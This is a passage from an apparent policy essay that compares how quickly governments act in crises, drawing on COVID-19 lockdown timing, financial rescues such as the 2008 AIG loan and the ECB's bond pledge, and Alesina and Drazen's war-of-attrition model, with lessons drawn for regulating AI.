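Governments could also use AI to shorten their own procedures. Ball doubts that they will manage this soon, because agencies tend to adopt new technology later than private companies. As a result, companies use advanced AI to build their products while regulators review them with older tools. This adoption gap is one reason Ball prefers private auditors, and one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start testing AI advisers now.

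In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious proposal of giving AI systems "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about and why, which the systems could apply to new situations. They note that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, and they attribute part of the delay to how little institutions record about people's values. A vote or a purchase, for example, shows what someone chose but not the reason.

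Suppose a town limits noise at night because residents need sleep. A system given that reason could apply it to a new kind of delivery drone without waiting for the council to rewrite the rule. Deciding values in advance and leaving specific cases open could work better for unforeseen dangers than a list of triggers. Somebody would still have to check that the system had interpreted the reason correctly, and Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as mostly theoretical.

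Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is optimistic about ordinary bureaucracy because he thinks AI can help agencies gather information, reason about it and make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine. The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo considers what agencies can do but not what they want. An official who has already made a decision could use AI to produce a more impressive justification for it.

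Broughel's main example is the American procedure for making regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike down the rule. A detailed comment used to take time and expertise, so it was a sign that the sender knew the subject and cared about it. AI lets anyone produce one with almost no effort. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop sending them.

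The procedure has some value that could be lost. In a government survey of 52 agency offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. This is the agencies' own account, but it is some evidence against Broughel's claim that the public part of the process is largely a formality.

Caputo answers that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies' reasoning, though he agrees that legal reform is probably necessary too. His answer is reasonable when the flaw is in the published reasoning, because a court's AI could find a bad calculation, but it works less well when the true motive never appears in the record. Broughel proposes holding agencies responsible for what their rules achieve. For instance, an agency could state beforehand how many AI-assisted break-ins it expects a rule to prevent, and report two years later how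 many the rule did prevent.

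## Pandemic evidence: which governments acted first and whether it saved lives

In early 2020, almost every government faced the same new virus within about three months. Most eventually took the same measures, such as closing schools, banning gatherings and ordering people to stay at home, but they started at different times. COVID-19 is therefore the best test so far of whether a government's structure affects how quickly it decides, and whether deciding quickly helps.

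Delay is harmful in an epidemic because each infected person infects others. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. A country with 1,000 infections today would have about 5,000 a week later and 25,000 two weeks later.

Infections tend to fall more slowly during a lockdown than they rose before it. Suppose they double every three days before a lockdown and halve every ten days during it. Reversing one week of growth then takes about 23 days. A government that waits a week to spare people a lockdown would therefore have to keep them in it more than three weeks longer to reach the same low level of infection. So people who care most about liberty also have a reason to want a quick decision.

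### Did centralized governments act sooner?

Many researchers measure the response with an Oxford University index that scores each country's restrictions every day from 0 (none) to 100. Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues used it in *The 'Great Lockdown' and its Determinants* to follow 132 countries from January 1 to April 20, 2020. They compared how strict countries' rules were the same number of days after each reached ten known cases, allowing for the number of cases and for lasting differences between countries. Countries with fewer than four levels of government adopted stricter rules than countries with four or more.

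Ferraresi and colleagues think the most likely reason is that several levels of government find it hard to coordinate. They also mention a referee's suggestion that, if an outbreak begins in one region, a decentralized country may lock down only that region. Its national response would then look weaker on the index, although it might be the better policy. The number of levels of government is also a crude measure of who holds power. France has communes, departments and regions, but the national government makes most of the big decisions.

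*The Timing of Implementation of COVID-19 Lockdown Policies* (Tselios, 2024) looked at when containment began instead of how strict it was. It also found that more decentralized countries started later, as did larger and more densely populated ones.

Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses*, came to the opposite conclusion about 36 OECD countries. They measured delay by the number of known cases per million people a country had when its government first imposed at least two "hard measures", such as closing schools and shops. In their model, unitary states, where the national government holds final authority, waited until they had roughly three times as many cases per million as comparable federal states (a coefficient of 1.0 to 1.2 on a natural-log scale). If cases were doubling every three days, that is a delay of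 nearly five days.

This result is fragile, because only eight of the 36 countries were federal. The measure of speed also depends on testing, since a country that tests few people has few known cases and so appears to have acted early. Some of the hard measures may not have covered a whole country, which would favor federations whose regions could act separately. Bel and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. In their model, government structure accounted for only 11% of the predictive power, compared with 37% for dependence on trade and tourism, which made a lockdown more costly, and 27% for health spending.

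A hypothetical example shows how such studies can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a federation has ten regions with equal populations. One region locks down on day 5 and the other nine on day 15, while a centralized neighbor locks down everywhere on day 10. The federation is five days faster if a researcher uses the date of the first lockdown, but five days slower if the researcher uses the date when the whole country was covered. The number of infections depends on where the virus was, which neither method measures. The table assumes that infections double every three days and that nobody travels between regions.

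| Where the infections were on day 0 | Growth before lockdown in the federation | Growth before lockdown in the centralized neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the region that acts first | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| Spread evenly over all ten regions | 29-fold | 10-fold |

A federation does better than a centralized government if the region with the outbreak is the one that acts early, but much worse if the virus has already spread everywhere. Centralized government is safer when a problem is widespread before anyone notices it.

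### Parties and democracy

*Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* (Wang and Qu, 2024) examines which combinations of conditions led governments to impose a strict lockdown between March 1 and April 15, 2020. Ten of the countries had few parties and a majority government, and seven of those locked down. Eight had more scattered power and a higher risk of state fragility, and five of those locked down. The severity of the outbreak mattered less, and Wang and Qu conclude that the decision depended more on a government's ability to impose a lockdown than on its need for one.

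Those rates are 70% and 63%, so a different decision in one country could have reversed their order. The study also records whether a country locked down, not how soon. A government that contained the virus early with milder rules might never have needed a lockdown, but the study would count it as having failed to impose one.

The pandemic gives little support to the idea that democracies act more slowly than autocracies. Across 152 countries, neither a country's democracy score nor its press freedom predicted how fast its restrictions rose towards their peak between January and April 2020. Restrictions rose fastest by far in China, a one-party state, and Taiwan, a democracy. China's early speed also did not help it end its zero-COVID policy in good time. *The Interplay of Policy and Institutions during COVID-19* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) studied 140 countries and found that democracies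 responded faster and had lower death rates.

Other researchers have found that democracies were slower, at least to introduce strict measures. Sorsa and Kivikoski's *COVID-19 and democracy* (2023) reviewed 94 early articles and concluded only that democracy appears to affect some aspects of the response. The results are mixed, so any general advantage for authoritarian governments was probably small.

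### Power moved during the pandemic

Studies usually label each country either centralized or decentralized, but several governments changed who made decisions as the pandemic went on. In Germany's first wave, the states or local authorities issued 97% of the measures. Their share fell to 64% in the second wave and to zero in the third, which ended in spring 2021. Finland went the other way, from no local measures in the first wave to 60% in the second and 93% in the third. Calling Germany decentralized and Finland centralized is therefore accurate for spring 2020 but not for a year later.

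These percentages are based on the number of legal texts, so a local rule about masks on buses counts as much as a national curfew. In Britain, 79% of first-wave measures came from below the national level, yet a public inquiry later found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on London to lead.

Most European governments moved power to the center in the first wave, and many handed some of it back in the second or third. That sequence makes sense if everyone needs the same basic measure at the start and conditions differ more between regions later. Regional decisions can also help governments learn by comparing what different regions tried.

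### Britain acted late with few people to persuade

Britain is the clearest case of a centralized state that acted late. Its government had a large majority in the House of Commons and could have ordered a lockdown for England on any day in March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, accepted that by March 23 the government had to order a lockdown, but criticized the failure to act before one became unavoidable.

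Much of the delay arose because the British government was slow to see how serious the situation was. It could test few people and had no adequate system for tracking the spread of the virus. The health department gave misleading assurances, and officials widely believed that the country was well prepared. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by March 13 that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. If it was four times higher and infections were doubling every three days, the government's estimates were six days out of date.

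The government then advised people to keep their distance on March 16 and ordered a lockdown on March 23. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in the ten days from March 13 to March 23, although growth probably slowed as people followed the advice. The need to get others' agreement can't explain this delay, because the prime minister often sidelined even the Cabinet.

Overconfidence is a better explanation for late action. On March 10, 2020, the French president and the Spanish prime minister each said that a strong health system was the best preparation and that a lockdown was unnecessary. Both countries were in lockdown within a week. Bel and colleagues found this pattern across the OECD, where countries that spent more on health let cases climb higher before they acted. Even a minister who can decide alone will act late if they see no urgency.

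The four UK governments responded differently to rising infections in autumn 2020, which allows a comparison within one country.

| Government | How ministers decided | Response in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, for England | The center often bypassed the Cabinet | Weak restrictions despite warnings, then a national lockdown on November 5 |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers held authority | Quick, strict local measures and no national lockdown that autumn |
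| Wales | The full Cabinet, mostly by consensus | A two-week lockdown from October 23, 18 days after advice to do more |
| Northern Ireland | A power-sharing executive with party disputes | A four-week lockdown from October 16, though advisers had called for six weeks |

The number of people who had to agree doesn't predict which of the four UK governments acted first. Scotland and England both left decisions to a few people, but only Scotland acted quickly. Wales needed broad agreement and lost 18 days. England lost about a month, since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks a short lockdown there in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary. Northern Ireland is the best evidence that vetoes cause delay, since its politically divided executive made decisions chaotically. Four governments are too few to settle the question, and the virus was more widespread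 in some nations than in others.

Preparation mattered as well as speed. None of the four governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown when they imposed it, and none had looked closely enough at what closing schools would do to children. By contrast, when Britain became the first country to approve a COVID vaccine, in December 2020, it already had a specialist regulator, legal powers and an established way of judging the evidence.

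Experience helped too, though not immediately. In late 2020, all four governments failed to prepare for a more infectious variant, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls entirely foreseeable. When the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, they delayed relaxing the rules so that more people could get vaccinated first.

### How many lives a week was worth

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reports that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after March 16, 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London modeled this scenario and estimated that first-wave deaths would have fallen by 48%, from about 48,000 to about 25,000.

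The 48% cut is well below the simplest estimate. If infections double every *d* days and then follow the same path after lockdown, locking down a week earlier prevents a share of deaths equal to 1 − 2^(−7/*d*). With *d* = 3, that is 80%. A 48% cut corresponds to infections doubling only about once a week (*d* = 7.4). The most likely reason is that people had already begun to avoid each other between March 16 and March 23, so the last week before lockdown added fewer infections than it would have in an unchecked epidemic.

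Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made a similar estimate for the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They fitted a model of the virus's spread within and between counties to reported cases and deaths, then reran it with the same fall in transmission happening earlier. In the May 2020 version, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by May 3, or 55% of the total, and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83%.

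*The effect of nonpharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 infections* cites research on about 4,000 Italian municipalities. That research found that closing businesses a week earlier could have saved 25% of the lives lost.

| Country | Share of deaths prevented by acting a week earlier | Doubling time that gives the same share |
|---|---|---|
| England | 48% | 7.4 days |
| United States | 55% | 6.1 days |
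| Italy (business closures) | 25% | 17 days |

These estimates have drawn criticism. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact (GB News, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, complains that the inquiry would not consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths.

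The critics are right that nobody observed the earlier lockdown, and the models could be wrong about its effect. People stayed home partly because of government orders and partly because the news frightened them. A government could have issued its orders a week earlier, but it couldn't have made the frightening news arrive earlier. Pei, Kandula and Shaman shifted the whole fall in transmission earlier, including any part that was voluntary, so they probably overstate what an earlier order alone would have achieved.

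The English estimate stops on July 1, and some people who escaped infection in spring could have caught the virus in the next wave. But vaccination began in December, so delaying an infection by several months could still save a life.

Comparisons between countries avoid some of these problems but have others. *Timing is Everything when Fighting a Pandemic* (2020), a study of Spain, warns that the timing of government action wasn't random, so a link between early action and fewer deaths may not be causal. A government that acts early may also have better hospitals or more cautious citizens.

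Comparisons between countries mostly favor acting early. Fang and colleagues found higher death rates in countries that were slower to restrict international travel. *Lockdown policies and the dynamics of the first wave* found that European countries where the virus arrived later had an advantage, but that some lost it by responding too slowly. However, faster restrictions were not associated with fewer deaths in individualistic countries where people distrusted the government. The claim that earlier action saved lives in the first wave is fairly secure, but any particular estimate of how many is not.

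### Did government structure change the death toll?

A government's structure could affect deaths through how quickly it acts and how well it carries out its decisions. Shafi and Mallinson (*Policy performance in crisis*, 2025) compared cumulative cases and deaths in 80 countries during 2020. They measured federalism with an index of how much power regions have over their own affairs and over national decisions. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 15% more deaths, after controlling for the number of parties, population density, the share of people over 65 and how abruptly policy changed. The result held when they left out autocracies, some of which may have underreported deaths.

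They had expected federal countries to change policy in bigger jumps after longer periods of inaction, but the pattern was about the same everywhere. They therefore suspect that federal countries were worse at carrying out decisions, with regions applying rules unevenly and leaders giving the public conflicting messages.

This relies on death rates that cannot be right. Shafi and Mallinson report 351 deaths per thousand people in the United States, 195 in Brazil and 149 in India. The American figure would mean that COVID killed more than a third of the population in 2020. The figures match each country's total deaths, in thousands. Dividing those totals by population gives about 1.1 deaths per thousand people in the United States and 0.1 in India, so India, which has the third-highest reported figure, had roughly a tenth of the American death rate.

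Many of the largest countries are federations, so comparing total deaths will make federalism look harmful even if it has no effect. Without the three biggest countries, the average is still 38.5 for countries with high regional authority and 4.5 for those with low authority, but the remaining federations may also be larger than average. If the statistical model used the same totals, country size could explain much of its result, because the model did not control for total population. It did not control for income either.

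Among 25 European countries, federal and highly decentralized ones had fewer deaths per 100,000 people through the first three waves than centralized ones. But they were also richer, and richer countries had fewer deaths in every group. After accounting for income, neither a country's structure nor the way it divided decisions during the pandemic clearly explains the differences. Decentralized Italy and Spain had higher death rates than France and the Netherlands, which are less decentralized.

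The choice of countries and dates also affects the results. Comparing only European countries leaves out the giant federations that dominate worldwide averages, and European governments had broadly similar hospitals and statistics. Many countries in central and eastern Europe had few deaths in the spring of 2020 but many the following winter. A study that ended in June would have missed those later deaths, making their governments look more successful than they would in a study that ran until the next spring.

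Countries that kept their usual division of power throughout the pandemic, such as Germany, tended to do better than those that changed it, although Croatia was an exception. Familiar procedures may work better under pressure, or governments may have reorganized because their outbreaks were already out of control. In either case, the pandemic gives no good reason to expect fewer deaths in a country just because its government is centralized or federal.

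### How far the comparison with AI goes

The harm from a delay depends on how many doublings happen during it, for AI as for a virus. An epidemic that doubles every three days goes through two and a third doublings in a week. At a doubling time of four months, AI takes a little over nine months to go through as many. The EU spent three years on the AI Act, or nine doublings, so by this measure even Britain's government responded faster to the pandemic. At a three-day doubling time, an epidemic would go through nine doublings in 27 days.

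Warnings also come late with both pandemics and AI. People die of COVID weeks after they catch it, so when deaths start to rise, many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. Similarly, the break-ins by AI agents went unnoticed for months. Officials also depend on the AI test results that companies choose to share, much as British ministers had to rely on too few COVID tests.

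But COVID was a known kind of threat. Epidemiologists could already calculate how a respiratory virus would spread, and they knew that reducing contact between people would slow it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the British government's scientific advisers gave high-quality advice at extreme speed. Officials who worry about AI have no similar body of past cases, and acting a week earlier helps only if the government knows what to do.

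Governments also had daily counts of cases and deaths. The counts were incomplete, but a minister could see within a few weeks whether a measure was working, and then tighten or lift it. When cases doubled, deaths roughly doubled a few weeks later. There is no daily count of dangerous AI behavior, and METR's time horizons can't substitute for one.

Countries that the virus reached late could also learn from others. In the OECD comparison by Bel and colleagues, governments acted at a roughly 50% lower case count for each additional country that had already locked down when the virus reached them. Governments may not have this advantage with AI, because a company can release a model in most of the world on the same day.

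A lockdown was also comparatively easy to undo. A government that locked down for two weeks and then found it was wrong could reopen the shops, though children would not get back their lost weeks of school. In the option model, a government should act on weaker evidence when it can recover most of a measure's cost. A 60-day hold on releasing a new AI model would be similarly easy to undo, but a large new agency would be harder.

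The hypothetical federation with ten regions may be the most useful comparison for the United States. When a problem is concentrated in one region, that region can protect the others by acting early, and several of the leading American AI companies are based in California. But a California law can't reach a developer in Beijing, just as a lockdown in one region can't stop the virus from spreading in the other nine.

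## Financial crisis evidence: delegated powers, legislatures and the euro area

A bank can fail within days of a rumor, so financial crises often leave governments less time than epidemics do. They also make it easier to compare ways of making decisions, because a central bank and a legislature have sometimes faced the same crisis in the same weeks. A central bank manages a country's money and lends to its commercial banks. Most legislatures have delegated this work, so central bankers can act without asking the legislature first.

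| Decision | Who had to agree | Time taken | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to the insurer AIG, United States, 2008 | Five Federal Reserve governors | One day after Lehman Brothers failed | $85 billion |
| Bank rescue law, United States, 2008 | House, Senate and president | 14 days | $700 billion |
| First euro area rescue fund, 2010 | Every euro area government | One weekend | €500 billion |
| Permanent euro area rescue fund, 2010–2012 | States holding 90% of its capital, most through their parliaments | 22 months | €500 billion |
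| European Central Bank's bond pledge, 2012 | A majority of its Governing Council | Six weeks from speech to terms | No fixed limit |
| Guarantee for two banks' depositors, United States, 2023 | Two agency boards and the Treasury secretary | About two days | $208 billion |
| Japan's first general bank recapitalization, 1998 | Parliament | Almost four years | ¥13 trillion offered |

These times have different starting points, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

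### The United States in 2008

On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. AIG, an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, was close to default. It had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments. As those investments lost value, AIG had to give the banks more and more collateral, which they could keep if it didn't pay.

On September 16, the five governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, voted unanimously to lend AIG up to $85 billion, with the Treasury secretary's support. In the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, they explained that they feared a default would set off runs on money market funds and raise borrowing costs across the economy. They could act within a day, without waiting for legislation, because Congress had authorized the Fed in 1932 to lend to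 almost any business in an emergency.

The Treasury also wanted $700 billion to deal with bad mortgage assets across the banking system, which only Congress could provide. The House rejected the plan on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. Two days later, the Senate passed a version with extra tax breaks by 74 votes to 25. The House accepted it on October 3 by 263 to 171, and the president signed it immediately. The process took 14 days, according to CBS News' *Historic Bailout Bill Clears House*.

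The Fed was about two weeks faster than Congress, but two weeks is very quick for a 451-page law. Fear was much of the reason Congress moved so fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning* attributed the 58 extra votes to the market's fall, the public reaction to it, four days of lobbying and the tax breaks.

Congress had also left the Treasury free to change its plan. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad assets, but on October 14 it announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on bank shares. If the law had allowed only the original plan, that change would have needed another vote.

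### Many governments, one weekend

In May 2010, investors feared that Greece, Ireland and Portugal wouldn't be able to repay their debts. Euro area leaders met on Friday, May 7, and gave the European Commission until Sunday to propose a rescue fund. Finance ministers then had to agree before Asian markets opened on Monday. The European Stability Mechanism's *The €750 billion weekend*, an official history based on interviews with participants, describes how close they came to failing.

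The Commission wanted to borrow money with guarantees from member states. Germany refused, mainly because it didn't want the Commission to control the fund. After midnight, an official suggested a separate company that the states would own and that would expire after three years, and Germany accepted. A senior official had thought €200 billion would be enough, but he asked for €400 billion because he expected others to bargain him down, which nobody did. The ministers then added €40 billion to bring the total, including a smaller €60 billion fund, to a round €500 billion. They counted on another €250 billion from the International Monetary Fund.

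The governments reached a deal in one night even though each had a veto. Getting parliaments to approve later changes was harder. In July 2011, leaders agreed to strengthen the bailout fund. In October, the vote in Slovakia brought down the government, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovak MPs approve bailout fund*. One small coalition party had refused to support the change, although Slovakia provided only about 1% of the guarantees. Two days later, 12 weeks after the leaders' agreement, the opposition supplied the missing votes in exchange for early elections.

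Leaders met 11 times in 2011, and that December they weakened the unanimity rule for the permanent fund that would replace the first one. According to the ESM's *Meeting at the opera*, 85% of the votes would be enough in an emergency. Only Germany, France and Italy had enough votes to block an emergency decision alone, so the number of countries with a veto over such decisions fell from 17 to three.

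But setting up the fund took almost two years. In December 2010 leaders decided to create it, and in February 2012 they signed its treaty. Germany's parliament approved the treaty on June 29, but the country's president waited for the Constitutional Court to rule on a legal challenge. Spain and Cyprus had already asked for help. The court normally takes years to reach a full ruling, but it gave a preliminary one on September 12, according to the ESM, and the fund opened on October 8.

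### The European Central Bank's pledge

While the German judges were still deliberating, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), ended the worst of the panic with a speech on July 26, 2012. He said the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On September 6, the ECB announced that it would buy the short-term bonds of countries that accepted conditions, with no limit set in advance on the amount.

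*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) compared changes in bond yields, the return that investors demand for lending to a government, on the announcement days and the days after them with normal daily changes, allowing for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. Two-year yields fell by about two percentage points in Italy and Spain and hardly moved in Germany and France. The ECB had not bought any bonds under the program when the paper was published. Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, but their method is standard and the fall in yields is well documented.

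The ECB's Governing Council decides by majority, so Germany's central bank president could vote against the plan but couldn't stop it. A country like Slovakia couldn't have stopped it either.

The ECB still depended on politicians, because it would buy a country's bonds only if that country was in a rescue program, and its pledge therefore relied on the fund that parliaments had taken so long to approve. The ECB also waited more than two years after the crisis became acute in spring 2010 before Draghi made his promise.

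### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the 16th largest bank in the United States, after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000, and about 88% of SVB's deposits were above that limit. New York's regulator closed another large bank, Signature, that Sunday.

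A 1991 law requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way, which often means losses for large depositors. The law allows an exception when such losses would endanger the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's governors must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that these steps took about two days. The Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced on Sunday evening that they would protect every depositor.

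That is three veto players, the same number that must agree to pass an American law. They were fast partly because they were like-minded, as Tsebelis's theory would suggest. Both boards voted unanimously.

They also had live figures that examiners got from other banks over the weekend, showing how fast deposits were leaving and which kinds of customers were withdrawing them. The law already required the FDIC to recover any loss by charging the banks. The Fed set up a program of one-year loans to any eligible bank, with $25 billion of loss protection from the Treasury.

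Deposits at smaller banks stabilized within weeks. GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped but can't separate its effect from that of the loan program, which the Fed announced at the same time.

The same agencies had been slow before the crisis. SVB's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, and it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its staff hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough, and partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision. The FDIC blamed a staff shortage for its slow response at Signature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). In both cases, supervisors knew about the danger and had the power to act, but nothing forced them to act until depositors ran.

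### Japan's lost years

Japan's property and share prices peaked around 1990 and then collapsed, leaving its banks with loans that borrowers couldn't repay. The remedy was recapitalization, which means putting public money into banks so that they can absorb losses and keep lending. Japan didn't set up a general program for this until 1998.

Hiroshi Nakaso, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, told YPFS, a Yale University program on financial stability, that the tool his colleagues missed most was public capital. The central bank could lend to troubled banks, but loans couldn't make up for the banks' losses. Only the government could provide capital, and it did so almost four years after the trouble began. Regional vetoes didn't cause this delay, because Japan's central government has authority over the whole country.

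Supervisors had also followed what Nakaso's *The financial crisis in Japan during the 1990s* (2001) calls a "convoy" system, which kept even the weakest banks from failing. A bank that supervisors will not let fail has little reason to admit its losses. In 1996, the government spent about ¥0.7 trillion on failed housing lenders, and public anger made politicians more reluctant to help the banks themselves.

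The 1998 program proved too small in practice. Parliament made ¥13 trillion available, but 21 institutions took only ¥1.8 trillion between them, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Capital Injections*. Banks probably feared that asking for help would make them look weak. The government put in about four times as much in 1999. Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) argue in *Will the U.S. Bank Recapitalization Succeed?* that the rescues were still only partly successful until the economy recovered in 2003. They describe weak banks propping up "zombie" companies that should have closed.

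### Why each side waits for the other

Most people involved in such crises know that somebody will eventually have to pay, so it is puzzling that they don't settle early on who it will be. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) explains the delay as a war of attrition, a term from biology for a contest in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

In their model, a government has a growing debt and two groups must agree on new taxes to stop it. The group that gives in pays the larger share. Until then, both suffer from inflation and other damage, but neither knows how much the other is suffering. Let *h* be the chance that the other side gives in during the next month, *G* what a group saves if that happens, and *w* what a month of waiting costs it. A group holds out as long as:

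*hG* > *w*

Suppose the bill is $100 billion, the side that gives in pays $70 billion, and waiting costs each side $2 billion a month. Then *G* is $40 billion, and waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the other side has more than a 5% chance of giving in during that month.

| How the two sides split the bill | Saved by holding out (*G*) | Monthly chance of the other side giving in that justifies waiting |
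|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | $0 | None, so they settle at once |
| 55/45 | $10 billion | More than 20% |
| 70/30 | $40 billion | More than 5% |
| 90/10 | $80 billion | More than 2.5% |

Suppose one side gives in after ten months. Counting the cost of waiting, the loser has paid $90 billion and the winner $50 billion. An even split on the first day would also have cost the winner $50 billion, so ten months of fighting gained the winner nothing and cost the loser an extra $40 billion.

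Both sides were acting rationally, because each could reasonably hope that the other would give in first. If both had known from the start which of them found waiting more painful, that side would have given in immediately, because it would have lost anyway. As the months pass without a concession, each learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped, and *h* falls until one side decides waiting is no longer worth it.

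Alesina and Drazen conclude that delay lasts longer when the burden is more unequal or when something cushions the pain of waiting, such as wages that rise automatically with inflation. Such cushioning may help explain the delay in Japan, where supervisors let banks hide their losses. In Washington, the market's fall on September 29 made waiting more painful.

Delay of this kind produces little useful knowledge. In a war of attrition, each side mostly learns how long the other can hold out, whereas a government that waits in the option model from the case for slow decisions learns whether a danger is real. The French plan that succeeded in 1926 closely resembled one that had failed in 1924, and Germany's successful plan of November 1923 resembled several earlier attempts.

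Such a war doesn't always end fairly. In France and Italy, the cost fell mainly on workers. Germany's government broke the deadlock in 1923 after parliament let it rule by decree. Alesina and Drazen expect countries to act sooner where opponents find it harder to veto a plan, but the weaker side may then pay most of the cost.

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the model on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, just after taking office, when one party held a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. This is the best evidence from economic policy that fewer veto players mean quicker action, though almost everyone already knows how to fix deficits and inflation.

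### Federal and centralized states

Dietmar Braun and Philipp Trein (2014), in *Economic and financial crises can change the dynamics of federal relationships*, studied 11 federations, including the United States, Germany, India and Australia, and no centralized states. Writers on crises sometimes cite them for the finding that federal and centralized states did about equally well after 2007, but they didn't make that comparison.

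*Federal Dynamics in Times of Economic and Financial Crisis* (2014), a journal article covering 11 countries, found that federations had trouble coordinating. In Australia and South Africa, some regional governments spent national grants on their own purposes instead of on fighting the recession. Regions in several countries argued over who should support whom, and some borrowed too much. However, power over taxes and spending didn't move to the center as it had in the 1930s, and the article reports that these tensions challenged the federal order in only one of the 11 countries.

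Many American states had rules limiting their deficits, so they quickly cut spending while the national government was trying to increase it. In this way, one level of government's quick decision can cancel out another's.

*Fiscal Federalism in Times of Crisis*, by the economists Dirk Foremny and Jürgen von Hagen, compares federal and unitary states. Regional and local governments in Europe's federal countries ran much larger deficits in the recession, partly because they spent more on social protection. In unitary countries, the national government sent local governments more money, but in those that fell into a debt crisis after 2009, the national government failed to protect local governments. These results concern who bore the cost and don't show which kind of state decided sooner.

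Individual cases from October 2008 suggest that federal structure didn't slow governments much once a panic had begun. Britain, the most centralized of the large European states, announced a plan to recapitalize its banks on October 8. The US Treasury followed six days later. Germany's cabinet approved a €480 billion rescue law on October 13, and both chambers of parliament, including the one where the states vote, passed it on October 17.

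### What the delays cost

Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of Japan's delay. Posen (2009), an economist who advised governments on the Japanese crisis, told Congress that Japan and the United States had adopted similar remedies for earlier banking crises "only after delay cost dearly", but he gave no estimate in that passage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009) reports that Japan provided $399 billion to its banks and had recovered $195 billion. The unrecovered $204 billion is the cost of the whole rescue, and an earlier rescue would also have cost something.

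The evidence on lost output is also inconclusive. The Bank of England's *Dealing with a banking crisis* compares Japan's early slump with Britain's after 2008 and finds similar shortfalls in output, although Britain recapitalized its banks within weeks. The shocks differed, so a quicker rescue might still have helped Japan. But delay probably did more to prolong Japan's troubles than to cause the initial slump.

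If the ECB's announcements of its pledge cut two-year yields by two percentage points, Italy or Spain paid roughly €4 billion more in interest on every €100 billion borrowed for two years before the pledge than they would have afterwards. This estimate leaves out lost jobs and failed businesses, so the full cost was higher. It also assumes that the same promise would have worked earlier, when no permanent fund was on the way and investors had less reason to believe it.

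### Was delegation the reason for speed?

The American cases of 2008 are the strongest evidence for delegation, because the Fed, which needed five votes to act, and Congress, which needed hundreds, were working in the same country and the same two weeks. The ECB could also make a promise that 17 governments had been unable to make together.

Four things made this possible. Central bankers had standing powers, so they didn't need a new law. They could create money, a tool that suited the problem. They had data from the banks they supervised and permanent staff who understood it. The Bank of Japan lacked only the right tool, and Japan's response took years. The American supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had the powers and knew of the problems, but let warnings accumulate.

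Centralization may still matter, because every delegated body that acted fast in these cases was a central one. The Fed didn't need approval from the 50 states, nor the ECB from 17 parliaments. Japan's experience shows that a centralized government can still be slow, but none of these cases shows a fast decision for a whole territory when each region had to approve it. The change to the euro fund took 12 weeks, which suggests that such decisions are slow.

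Legislatures with a deadline also seem to act faster than their reputation suggests. Congress took two weeks, Germany's parliament days, and euro area ministers one night. Decisions were much slower when the danger was growing but no market opening set a deadline, as in Japan before 1998. Delegated powers may therefore be most valuable before a panic, if officials are willing to use them then.

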